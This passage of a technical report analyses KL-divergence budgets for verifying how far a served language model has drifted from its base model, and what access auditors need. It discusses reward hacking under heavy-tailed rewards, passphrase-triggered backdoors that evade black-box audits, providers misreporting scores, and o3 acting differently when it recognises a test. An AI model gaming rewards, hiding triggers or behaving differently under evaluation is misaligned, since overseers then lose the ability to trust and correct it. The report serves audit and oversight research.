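Providers may also want to make distillation harder. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of another. Log-probabilities would clearly help a competitor do this, because they show how likely the original model was to produce each of several tokens, not just which one it sampled. However, none of the providers' documents discussed here gives distillation as a reason for withdrawing them.

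Text alone still leads the student towards the same distribution. Suppose the student trains on tokens drawn from q in the four-token example, and its loss for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives that token. The average loss is

Σ q(token) × −log student(token)

This is the same loss it would have if it trained on q's true probabilities, and it is lowest when the student matches q. Log-probabilities only reduce the noise. For a distribution over four tokens, the best estimation methods leave an average error of about 0.015 nats after 100 draws, while one complete list of log-probabilities gives q exactly. A real student also doesn't need 100 draws at every position, because it learns patterns from many texts.

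OpenAI has itself sold a service for text-based distillation. In its changelog entry for 1 October 2024, it announced a platform for fine-tuning cheaper models on the outputs of a larger one. The entry does not mention log-probabilities.

Withdrawing log-probabilities can make distillation more expensive, but it can't prevent it while the API returns text. The added expense depends on how well the student model generalizes from text. Withholding the teacher's reasoning is probably a stronger defence, because the student can't directly imitate steps it never sees. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* leaves open whether extraction is a greater threat than distillation through ordinary access.

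### The case for keeping log-probabilities

Researchers who monitor APIs see log-probabilities as a way to hold providers to account. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out that regulators assess a model at the start and then assume the provider will keep serving it. Users assume the same when they choose a fixed version. The researchers hope their results will lead users to demand log-probabilities, especially from companies that host open-weight models. They argue that unannounced changes to these models undermine the transparency that open weights are supposed to provide.

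Some of the researchers who developed the recovery methods also see benefits in what those methods reveal. Without the methods, customers have to trust that a model changes only when the provider announces a new version.

Providers could argue that text-only tests are an adequate substitute for log-probabilities when users can set the temperature to zero. Border Inputs, the test described earlier that uses nearly tied tokens, requires that setting, and it was about as sensitive as log-probability tracking and still cheap. GPT-6 Astra does not allow custom temperatures, so monitoring it with text alone requires tests that work at ordinary temperatures, such as Model Equality Testing, which was much less sensitive at a similar price.

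A provider could give log-probabilities only to approved auditors, which would allow monitoring without public access. The public would then depend on those auditors to notice and report changes.

There is also a commercial argument for more access. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) proposes that businesses adapt a closed model by using its logits and a small number of examples to adjust its next-token probabilities as it writes. In tests on four writing tasks, this made models better at using the right specialist terms. The paper also suggests that providers could sell a "logit mode" that protects their core technology.

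The extraction results described earlier count against that suggestion, because full logits would expose part of that technology. OpenAI's arrangement after March 2024 was a better compromise because it gave outsiders 20 log-probabilities per token, enough for sensitive monitoring, while preventing them from using a logit bias to recover the rest cheaply.

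## How much does a given divergence limit what a model can do?

Suppose an outsider has overcome these obstacles and knows that KL(q‖p) is at most 5 nats. This bound only weakly limits how likely the model is to do something its base model almost never does. Other quantities give much stronger limits, and the outsider can compute some of them from the same samples.

### How likely a rare output can become

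Take any kind of output that the base model produces with probability ε, and let a be its probability under the served model. As with the floors for Olmo and Qwen, splitting responses into this kind and the rest gives a lower limit on the divergence. If KL(q‖p) is at most D, then

a × log(a/ε) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − ε)) ≤ D

The left side is at least a × ln(1/ε) minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. That entropy is never more than ln 2, so

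a ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/ε)

With D = 5 and ε = one in a million, this limit is 5.69/13.8, or about 41%. A model could nearly reach it by producing the rare output 41% of the time and otherwise behaving exactly like the base model. Its log ratio would then be 12.9 on the rare output and −0.53 on everything else, which averages 5 nats.

The limit tightens only slowly as the output gets rarer under p, because it depends on the logarithm of ε. At a divergence of 5 nats, an output with a base probability of one in a trillion could still reach 20% in the served model. If the base model does something more than once in 148 responses, the same divergence sets no limit, and the served model could do it every time.

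Averaging over prompts weakens the guarantee further. A model could behave like the base model on 99 prompts out of 100 and, on the remaining one, always give an output that the base model would give one time in a million. Its average divergence would be only 0.14 nats.

These limits also help decide how accurately to measure the divergence. At around 5 nats, an error of half a nat in either direction only moves the limit to about 38% or 45%. To keep an output that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base model below one in a thousand, the divergence of the whole response would have to be under 0.006 nats. The numerical noise described earlier can add 0.55 nats to a 500-token response, which is enough on its own to raise the limit to 5.5%.

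A cap on every likelihood ratio is much stricter. If q never gives any output more than C times its probability under p, then a is at most C × ε. A cap of e^5, or about 148, limits the one-in-a-million output to 0.015%. The cap also guarantees a divergence of at most 5 nats, but a divergence of 5 nats doesn't guarantee the cap. The table gives the highest probability that a one-in-a-million output could reach under each kind of limit, using the exact inequality for the divergence:

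| Limit in nats | On the average log ratio, KL(q‖p) | On every log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |

Even 0.015% matters at scale. Over a million responses, it allows about 148 occurrences where the base model would average one.

### Using the whole distribution of likelihood ratios

An average discards most of what the individual likelihood ratios reveal. Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, replace it with a curve. For each rate at which the base model might show some behaviour, the curve gives the highest rate the served model could have. It covers every behaviour that a judge could score between 0 and 1. (Their letters are reversed: P is the changed model and Q the original.)

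The worst case is a behaviour made up of the outputs with the highest likelihood ratios, added in descending order until their combined base probability reaches the chosen rate. No other set of outputs with the same base probability has a higher rate under q, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. In the four-token example, A has the highest ratio, 1.60, so a behaviour with a base rate of 10% can reach at most 16%. Starting from the lowest ratios gives a lower limit of 2.3%. An outsider who knew only the divergence of 0.203 nats could rule out only rates above 33%.

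Kulynych and Asoodeh estimate the curve like this:

1. Draw n responses from the base model and compute each one's likelihood ratio.
2. Sort the ratios from largest to smallest.
3. For each k, add up the k largest ratios and divide by n. This estimates the highest rate under q for a base rate of k/n.
4. Divide every value by the last one, so that the curve ends at 1.

The method requires scoring access to the served model, and its error bound grows in proportion to the largest possible ratio. Guaranteeing an estimate within one percentage point with 95% confidence requires about 7.4 million responses if no ratio exceeds 10, and about 1.6 billion if no ratio exceeds e^5.

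Before rescaling, the ratios should average 1 over responses from p. If they average 0.3 in a sample, the sample has probably missed outputs that account for most of q's probability. Rescaling hides this by spreading that probability over the outputs the sample does contain, so the average before rescaling is worth reporting.

Samples from q are better for finding outputs that tuning made common. If q produces an output 41% of the time and the base model produces it once in a million responses, a handful of responses from q will include it, and its log ratio will be 12.9. An outsider can also build the curve from these samples by weighting each response by p/q to estimate how common it is under the base model.

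For the film-review model, the curve can give a much tighter limit than the divergence alone. The divergence of 6.76 nats would by itself let a one-in-a-million output reach a probability of 54%. If the model's log ratios follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation must be 3.68 nats for the probabilities to sum to one, which is close to the earlier estimate of 3.6. The boundary for the same output is then 14%.

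### Best-of-n when the procedure is known

Knowing how a provider optimized the model can tighten the limit much more. Under best-of-n sampling, the system can return a rare output only if at least one of the n draws contains it. Its probability is therefore at most

1 − (1 − ε)^n

whatever the reward. Kulynych and Asoodeh prove that this is the exact boundary when no two responses tie. For n = 10 and ε = one in a million, it is about one in 100,000. An outsider who knew only that the divergence was 1.40 nats would have to allow about 13%, or 15% by the simpler formula above. The true limit is so much lower because best-of-n never multiplies an output's probability by more than n.

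The paper's main comparison is with Pinsker's inequality, which limits the change in any rate to the square root of half the divergence. At n = 10, the new bound is 14 percentage points tighter where the two are closest, and 83 points tighter for behaviours that the base model almost never or almost always shows. Much of the 83-point advantage arises because Pinsker's inequality ignores how often the base model shows the behaviour. The KL-based bound in the paper's appendix, which gives the 13% figure, takes this into account.

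The same result limits how much selection can damage existing behaviour. If the base model refuses harmful requests 99% of the time, all ten draws will be refusals with probability 0.99^10, or about 90.4%. The refusal rate can't fall below that, even if the reward always favours compliance.

### A test with one model and three backends

Kulynych and Asoodeh also used the boundary to predict safety scores without judging new responses. Their reference model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, run in Hugging Face's transformers library with 16-bit numbers. They compared it with three versions served through vLLM: an ordinary one, one compressed to 8-bit numbers and one compressed to 4-bit integers. The reference model wrote responses of up to 512 tokens to prompts from three safety benchmarks, and each served version scored the same text. A Claude model judged how often the responses complied with harmful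 requests.

For the ordinary vLLM version, the predicted range was fairly narrow, within 5 percentage points of the reference score on one benchmark. The ranges for the compressed versions were wide, but on another benchmark the 4-bit version's measured score almost reached the lower limit. A wide range may therefore be a good reason to test a model again.

The experiment supports the method only for small changes in how a provider serves a model, since it didn't compare models before and after tuning. Each benchmark contributed only 100 or 200 prompts. With 200 samples, the method's guarantee limits the error only to 38 percentage points, even if no likelihood ratio exceeds 2. The researchers clipped log ratios at ±50 nats, which is far too loose to be a useful cap. They gave no error bars and released no code or data. They also estimated the divergence of the reference from the served version,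 KL(p‖q) in this report's notation, so their figures don't correspond to a budget on KL(q‖p).

### Divergence and over-optimization

Most research on KL limits addresses a narrower question than these bounds do, namely whether a limit stops a model from exploiting errors in its reward. Gao and colleagues fitted two formulas to the rise and fall of the true reward. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain was d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), so a developer who knew both constants could stop there.

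They also tried adding a KL penalty to the reward during reinforcement learning, which worked like stopping training early. The true reward depended on the divergence the model had reached, and the penalty didn't improve that reward at any given divergence. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The result supports using a KL limit as a stopping rule, at least for a fixed method and reward model.

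*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats divergence as an optimization budget. On four datasets, performance rose and then fell as divergence grew. Online methods, which train on the model's own fresh responses, generally performed better at the same divergence than offline methods, which train on a fixed collection, and they reached higher peaks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted methods with no separate reward model when quality was measured by win rates that GPT-4 judged. Over-optimization therefore occurs across different training methods, but performance doesn't peak at the same divergence for all of them.

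How large a budget is useful also depends on the preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true reward of the base model's responses as a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any positive number t, a standard inequality limits the average gain in reward to D/t + tσ²/2. Choosing the best t gives

gain ≤ σ × √(2D)

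which accounts for the square root in the earlier experiments. At 5 nats, the limit is 3.2 standard deviations. The same argument applies to losses, so under this assumption a KL limit also restricts how far the average true reward can fall.

The amount of preference data also limits the gain. With M comparisons, the gain is at most σ × √(2 ln(1 + 2sM)), where s is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with s = 1, 300,000 comparisons support a useful divergence budget of only about 13.3 nats, and doubling the data adds 0.7. The budget is lower when s is smaller.

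To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences and trained smaller reward models on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80.3% for √M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The experiment strongly supports slow growth with the amount of data but is weaker evidence for the exact formula.

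### When a small divergence still allows a large effect

The normal distribution matters in that argument because it makes extreme rewards very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

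For example, suppose the reward for a base model's response exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t². A served model could earn a reward above a million once in 10,000 responses, instead of once in a trillion, and otherwise behave like the base model. Its average reward would be at least 100, but its divergence would be only 0.0017 nats. If it instead earned a reward above a billion once in 10 million responses, its average would still be at least 100, and its divergence would fall to 0.0000024 nats. If these extreme rewards are errors, users get almost no benefit from the higher average.

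Kwa and colleagues found that two open reward models appeared to have light tails, so heavy-tailed error is not inevitable. The highest-scoring text they found in a separate search had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2 Chat. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02. In that case, a KL limit would work very well. However, their search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, and a future reward based on something like trading profits could easily have heavy tails.

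Light tails guarantee good results only if the error is also independent of the response's true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails in practice, which would explain why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimization with reward models that probably had light tails.

The base model can also be the source of the problem. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a base model that predicts what trusted people would do. In a new situation, an ideal predictor can't rule out simple behaviours that it has never seen those people avoid. For every rule that fits past behaviour, there is a variant that follows the rule until some unprecedented event and then pursues the reward above all else. Past data can't distinguish the two, so more training data doesn't lower the variant's weight relative to the original rule unless the event occurs.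 If describing the variant takes 20 extra bits, the predictor still gives it at least 2^−20 of the original rule's weight, and switching to it adds at most 13.9 nats of divergence over the model's remaining lifetime.

This result concerns an idealized predictor. Cohen and colleagues also trained a real language model, Mixtral 8x7B, with a KL limit and found that it exploited the same failure to rule out simple behaviour. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic. Even a served model identical to its base could do something the trusted people never would, so zero divergence is reassuring only if the base model is acceptable.

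### Limiting the average or limiting the ratios

The main reasons to use KL divergence as a budget are practical. An outsider can estimate it from ordinary samples, it adds up over tokens, and it tracks over-optimization well when the method is fixed. It also handles rare outputs better than total variation distance does. A 1% limit on total variation would let a model do something in 1% of its responses that the base model never does, even though the KL divergence would then be infinite. Cohen and colleagues defend KL on these grounds despite their own criticisms of it.

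KL penalties have a mixed record as a training tool. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that token-level KL penalties significantly reduce reward exploitation but are too restrictive. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that steering training towards solutions less sensitive to small changes in the weights outperformed a KL penalty in a range of experiments.

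A likelihood-ratio cap gives much better protection against rare outputs and heavy tails. With a cap of e^5, the average of any non-negative measure of harm can be at most 148 times its value under the base model. This cap would rule out the heavy-tailed example above, which needed a ratio of 100 million. But sampling can't prove that a cap holds for every possible response, and ordinary tuning would often break a strict cap. Under the bell-curve assumption, a cap that allowed 99% of the film-review model's responses would have to be about e^15.3, which is too loose to limit a one-in-a-million output.

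The chi-squared divergence is the average likelihood ratio over responses from q, minus 1, so very large ratios count far more than they do in KL. A limit of e^5 − 1 is weaker than a cap of e^5 but stronger than a KL limit of 5 nats, and it keeps the probability of the one-in-a-million output to about 1.2%. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves that a chi-squared penalty can guarantee an improvement in the true reward if the proxy reward correlates with it under the base model. In the paper's experiments, which included language-model tuning, a chi-squared penalty often gave a higher true reward than a KL penalty and was less sensitive to the penalty's strength. Chi-squared is harder to measure than KL because a few responses with enormous ratios can dominate the average.

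An outsider can also estimate an upper bound on how often q's responses exceed a chosen likelihood ratio. If none of 1,000 responses sampled from q is more than e^5 times as likely under q as under the base model, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.3% of all q's responses are. An output with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model can then have a probability of at most 0.3% + 0.015% under q, whereas a KL divergence of 5 nats would allow up to 41%. This bound uses the same samples and log-probabilities as the plain KL estimate, and it also depends on the API reporting log q accurately.

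## What access would a verifier of an optimization budget need?

A verifier is an outside party that checks whether a developer's served model has stayed within its optimization budget. The access it needs depends on what it wants to claim. A few requests can show that a model has changed, but requests alone cannot prove that its divergence stays below a limit on every prompt.

### What each claim requires

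| Claim | Access to the served model, q | Access to the base model, p | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model changed | Text, or the log-probabilities of one token | None | Earlier results from the same endpoint |
| The divergence is at least D | Text, or the log-probability of each generated token | Text, or scoring access | With text from both, D can be at most about ln N for N base responses |
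| The divergence is about D on these prompts | Log-probability of each generated token | Scoring access | Values that describe the system that chose the output |
| The divergence is at most D on these prompts, with stated confidence | The same | The same | A limit on the likelihood ratios, or a known selection procedure |
| The divergence is at most D on every prompt | Queries are not enough | Queries are not enough | A guarantee from the system's design, and proof that this system is running |

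The verifier needs both log q and log p for each response to claim that the divergence is about D, because the divergence is the average difference between them. Estimating either value by repeated sampling would usually take far too many requests. With both values, about 1,300 responses would give a standard error of 0.1 nats for the film-review model.

A small standard error doesn't establish an upper limit on the divergence. Suppose a model's ordinary responses have log ratios that average 1 nat, but once in 1,000 responses it writes 250 tokens of gibberish, each with a base probability of e^−20. The gibberish adds about 5 nats, so the true divergence is about 6 nats. A verifier who draws 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of seeing no gibberish, in which case they would report about 1 nat.

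Only unusually high log ratios cause this problem. The chance that q produces a response with a log ratio below −t is at most e^−t, because q gives such responses at most e^−t times the probability that p gives them. The verifier can therefore raise every log ratio below −5 to −5, which increases the true average by at most 0.007 nats. If no log ratio can exceed L, all the values then lie between −5 and L. For n independent responses, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence,

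KL(q‖p) ≤ sample average + (L + 5) × √(ln 20 / 2n)

Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, 99% of the film-review model's responses have log ratios below 15.3. If the provider enforced 15.3 as a limit, the margin would be 0.69 nats with 1,300 responses and 0.25 with 10,000. If the verifier knew only that p gives every token a probability of at least e^−30, L would be 7,500 for a 250-token response, and the margin with 10,000 responses would be 92 nats.

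A verifier who knows the selection procedure may not need an enforced limit. If the provider returns the best of n responses from the base model, no likelihood ratio exceeds n, and the best-of-n formula bounds the divergence without any sampling. If the candidates come from a tuned model, the API may report that model's log-probabilities and leave out the effect of selection. By the misreporting identity, the missing term is at most ln n − (n−1)/n. For example, if the true average of the reported values is 3 nats and each response is chosen from four candidates, the divergence is between 3 and 3.64 nats.

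The verifier must also decide who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a statistical test whose null hypothesis works like a legal presumption. If the verifier presumes compliance, it must find evidence of a violation, and finding none doesn't confirm that the provider complied. The provider therefore has little reason to disclose anything. If the verifier presumes that the provider has exceeded the budget, the provider must supply enough evidence to overturn that presumption. Verifying a claim of "at most D" requires the second kind of test, and the gibberish example shows why it can't succeed without some limit on the likelihood ratios.

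A limit on every prompt is hard to verify for a different reason. A provider could build a model that behaves exactly like its base until a prompt contains a secret 20-character passphrase. With 64 possible characters, there are about 10^36 passphrases, so a billion random guesses would almost certainly miss it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The paper suggests that auditors could get stronger assurances by understanding the computations inside the model, but notes that nobody yet knows how to do this thoroughly for large systems.

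The provider could instead build the limit into the server. For example, before sending a response, the server could score it with both models and replace it with a fresh base-model response if its log ratio exceeded 5. No output would then have more than e^5 + 1 times its base probability, so the divergence would be at most 5.01 nats on every prompt. The verifier would only have to confirm that this filter was running. However, under the same bell-curve assumption, the filter would replace 68% of the film-review model's responses, and those replacements would lack the benefits of tuning.

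### A minimal interface

A verifier who wants to estimate KL(q‖p) on chosen prompts needs much less than full access. The following would be enough:

- Both models stay fixed during the test, and the developer identifies the exact version of each.
- For each response, the server returns log q and log p for every generated token, including hidden reasoning and the end marker. The value of log q takes account of the temperature and any cut-off.
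- The developer discloses hidden prompts, decoding settings, how many candidates the system generates and how it chooses among them. It also states what text the base model receives before the response.
- The interface offers no logit bias and no list of alternative tokens, and the verifier can't generate text with the base model.

The server can score hidden reasoning without showing it by running the hidden tokens through the base model and returning only the scores. This gives the combined divergence of the reasoning and answer, which is an upper limit on the divergence of the answer alone.

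The plain estimate needs only the total log ratio of each response, so the developer could release just the totals and keep the token scores on its server for later checks. Releasing totals also preserves more accuracy than releasing rounded token scores, because most tokens in a confident response have log-probabilities close to zero. If the server rounded to the nearest 0.01, log-probabilities of −0.003 and −0.004 would both become zero, losing the difference of 0.001 nats. Over a 6,500-token response, differences of that size add up to 6.5 nats. Rounding a response's total to the nearest 0.1 nats would have almost no effect on the estimate.

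The server could support KL(p‖q) in the same way, by having the served model score the base model's responses without showing their text.

### What the interface would reveal to a competitor

Suppose the verifier requests 1,300 responses of 500 tokens each, or 650,000 tokens. Any customer can buy the text of the responses, so the extra exposure comes from the scores.

A competitor could learn little about the model's architecture from these scores. To find a hidden size of 4,096 with the subspace method described earlier, they would need log-probabilities for the same 4,097 tokens at each of 4,097 positions, or about 16.8 million values. The interface would return only 650,000 values for q, one per position, each for the token the model generated there. Repeating a prompt could produce several values for the first position, but a limit on repeated prompts would prevent this.

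The difference between log q and log p is more sensitive, because it can reveal what the developer rewarded. If tuning reached the exact optimum described in the first section, this difference would equal the response's reward divided by λ, minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Comparing the differences for two responses to the same prompt would therefore reveal which one the reward favoured, and by how much. If the verifier collected these differences for 1,300 responses in pairs, a competitor who obtained them would have 650 graded comparisons, slightly more than the 600 in the smallest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used to train a reward model. Real tuning doesn't reach the optimum exactly, so these comparisons would be imperfect.

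The developer could remove most of this exposure by allowing only one response per prompt. The constant would then differ between responses, so the competitor could not compare them directly. The divergence estimate would be no worse with 1,300 different prompts than with 650 pairs.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate the risks of several kinds of evaluator access. Their report comes from a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, and was supported by Google. For query access, including logits, they rate the risk of model theft as medium, mainly because an evaluator could train a copy on the outputs. They see a low risk that someone could learn enough about the development process to rebuild the model. Both ratings are only indicative, and they apply to an interface that reveals more about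 each position than this one would. The ratings don't cover access to the base model's scores, so they don't address the risk of exposing the reward.

### Three ways to supply it

The simplest option is a restricted API, where both models stay on the developer's servers and the verifier sends them prompts. Casper and colleagues describe research APIs that could also let auditors run their own procedures on a model without letting them copy its weights. An API is relatively cheap and lets the verifier repeat the measurement after each update.

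However, the developer controls both the scores and the model behind the endpoint. Misreported log-probabilities usually make the divergence look too small, so an API alone gives better evidence that the developer has exceeded its budget than that it has stayed within it. The verifier can check for a substituted model by comparing text from the audit endpoint with text from the public service. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar check, in which auditors build a statistical signature of the audited model and look for it in the deployed one. Such tests can miss some differences.

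At a secure site, the verifier runs both models itself on computers from which the weights can't be removed, so it no longer depends on the developer's log-probabilities. It can also use the Rao-Blackwellized estimator, measure the divergence in both directions, and use the models' internals to search for prompts where the models differ most. Casper and colleagues compare this arrangement to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

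A secure site can also be a secure enclave, a protected area inside a processor that keeps the model private from the verifier and the tests private from the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for such evaluations on NVIDIA's H100 chips, but only with small systems not in commercial use. With any secure site, the verifier still has to establish that the weights inside are the ones customers use.

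The third option leaves the calculation to the developer, which already has everything it needs. The verifier chooses the prompts, the developer records all the responses and scores, and the verifier then recomputes a random sample on a trusted copy of both models. A developer could lower the reported average by 3 nats by understating the totals for 10% of the responses by 30 nats each. Checking 29 responses at random would then have a 95% chance of including at least one altered total. If the developer understated each altered total by 300 nats, it would need to alter only 1% of them, and the verifier would have to check 299 responses for the same chance.

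Recomputing the scores doesn't show that the served model produced the text. Karvonen and colleagues address this by repeating the random draw. Many servers add random noise to each token's logit and choose the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines the noise, so a verifier with the same weights, settings and seed should choose the same token. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched, and when one didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. For each mismatch, the method measures how far the provider's token scored below the verifier's choice. It detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. A change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was harder to detect in one Qwen model when the provider and verifier used different GPUs.

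The verifier has to choose the seed. Otherwise the provider could try many seeds and return the response with the highest reward, and that response would still pass the check.

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove the need for a trusted copy, because it would let the developer prove that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a time of about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a single 500-token response would take about 15 days, and the base model's scores would need a separate proof.

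A verifier could also use hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what software and weights it ran. Brundage and colleagues reserve this for AAL-4, the highest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit provides. At AAL-4, auditors assume that a well-funded company may be trying to deceive them, and they take apart samples of its hardware to look for tampering. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-4 was not yet feasible, but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

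All three options also depend on having the right base model. A developer could present a partly tuned model as the base, which would make the measured divergence too small. To prevent a later substitution, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the base weights before tuning starts. This short string would almost certainly change if any weight did, but it wouldn't show how the developer had trained the model up to that point. Records that prove a model's training history would help. Brundage and colleagues include them at AAL-3, a level they also considered unready.

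A verifier who trusts the developer to report honestly can use the restricted API to claim that the divergence is about D. To claim that it is at most D without that trust, the verifier needs a secure site or random recomputation, and evidence that the same system serves the public. Random recomputation is probably better for regular checks, because the verifier recomputes only a small share of the responses.

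### What current proposals ask for

Recent proposals for outside audits include much of this interface, but none lists access to the base model's scores for text that the served model wrote, or to a measurement of divergence.

Proposals for auditor access differ on log-probabilities. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to send prompts and read the outputs, and they treat log-probabilities as further access that some audits need. Casper and colleagues consider outputs alone too little for a rigorous audit. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels and include log-probabilities at the second, AL2. Hurel and colleagues use the same scheme and place logits at that level. Brundage and colleagues ask for logits at their lowest level, AAL-1. Any of these arrangements could supply log q, provided that the values describe the final system and not just the model before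 decoding.

Researchers agree more about access to hidden reasoning. Charnock and colleagues include it at their lowest level, as do Brundage and colleagues. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, lists raw reasoning as part of the minimum access that outside evaluators need. Charnock and colleagues would also give evaluators the hidden prompt at AL1 and the sampling settings at AL2.

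These proposals don't provide enough access to the base model. Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators sample from versions saved at various points in training, and Brundage and colleagues also ask for access to several versions. A version saved at the end of pretraining would be the base model. But Charnock and colleagues define log-probability access as seeing the scores for a model's output tokens. For the base model, this would give log p only for its own responses, while KL(q‖p) requires log p for responses sampled from q. AL2 would be nearly sufficient if evaluators could also score text they supply. Casper and colleagues also come close, suggesting that auditors see both old and new weights when judging whether a developer has fixed a flaw.

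Several proposals call for access to "helpful-only" models or versions with fewer safety measures. These models may have gone through most of the same tuning as the released model, so they are not substitutes for the base model.

The gap is understandable, since most of these audits look for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour, and measuring divergence from the base model doesn't reveal either. The nearest thing to an optimization budget is Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-4 finding, in which hardware attestation and cryptographic records confirm that a company has kept to agreed restrictions on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities. That finding covers what training took place, but not how far it moved the model.

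Apollo Research's document also reports that some models recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model, removing the parts of its reasoning that mentioned a possible test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. A divergence measured on obvious test prompts could therefore differ from the divergence in ordinary use, even if every score is accurate. Prompts sampled from real conversations would be better.

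The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the most developed set of rules on evaluator access. Companies can use it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Charnock and colleagues, it calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but it does not specify what evaluators should receive. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research notes that for a company's in-house evaluators, "adequate access" includes reasoning, activations, gradients and logits where appropriate.

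The Code also requires outside evaluations, with exceptions. An encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says a company is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The access terms in these sources don't require a company to supply its base model or measure a divergence. The word "appropriate" is broad enough to cover both if an evaluator could show that a particular assessment needed them. The European Commission may also request access to models itself, and its enforcement powers would begin on 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

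In practice, evaluators have received much less. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They also found no case, as of January 2026, in which outside evaluators had full access to a closed model's internals. Companies have sometimes offered log-probabilities and some control over sampling. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 feasible because they think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and expect existing safeguards to handle any that remain. Scoring a few thousand responses would take an evaluator little time, so lack of access to the base model is a bigger obstacle to measuring divergence than the short deadlines.

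Apollo Research suggests that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what a company's own evaluators use, unless the company can show that they don't need it. This rule might help, because developers routinely compare a model with its base during training. A regulator could apply the rule to those comparisons, but would have to extend it from safety evaluations to training records.

### Developers' security objections

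The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include leading AI developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) supports outside assessment in suitable cases, but says assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary and companies should protect training data and weights. The restricted API fits this principle well, because the verifier receives a number for each response and never handles the weights. A secure site fits it less well. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as high when evaluators can read a model's internals, including its weights.

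Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators could use log-probabilities to work out architectural details, as the extraction research showed. They reply that companies can control access through technical and legal safeguards, such as temporary accounts, records of what each evaluator did, and confidentiality agreements. For this interface, leaving out logit bias and capping requests would provide most of the protection. Hurel and colleagues similarly recommend endpoints limited to a defined evaluation task.

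They also propose a strict ban on "distillation-style" data logging during an evaluation, to stop evaluators from collecting material to train a copy of the model. This could conflict with verification, because a verifier needs to keep some record of its results so that others can check them. The verifier could keep the prompts, the seeds and the total for each response, while the developer stores the text and publishes a hash of it.

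A base model may also answer harmful requests that a tuned model would refuse. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar concern, that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. The minimal interface avoids this because the base model only scores text that the served model has already written. Some of the risk remains if a verifier needs to continue prefixes with the base model or run it at a secure site.

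Auditors who work for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that developers already face a greater risk of this from their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. They also point to financial auditing, where contracts, professional standards and conflict-of-interest rules protect clients' secrets.

Outside access also takes staff time and money. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. These estimates cover far more than a divergence measurement, which would add little to the cost of an audit that already had the necessary access. Most of the extra cost would come from proving that the developer had not falsified its figures. Even at AAL-2, auditors assume that the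 company is not actively deceiving them, so an upper limit on divergence is no more reliable than that assumption.
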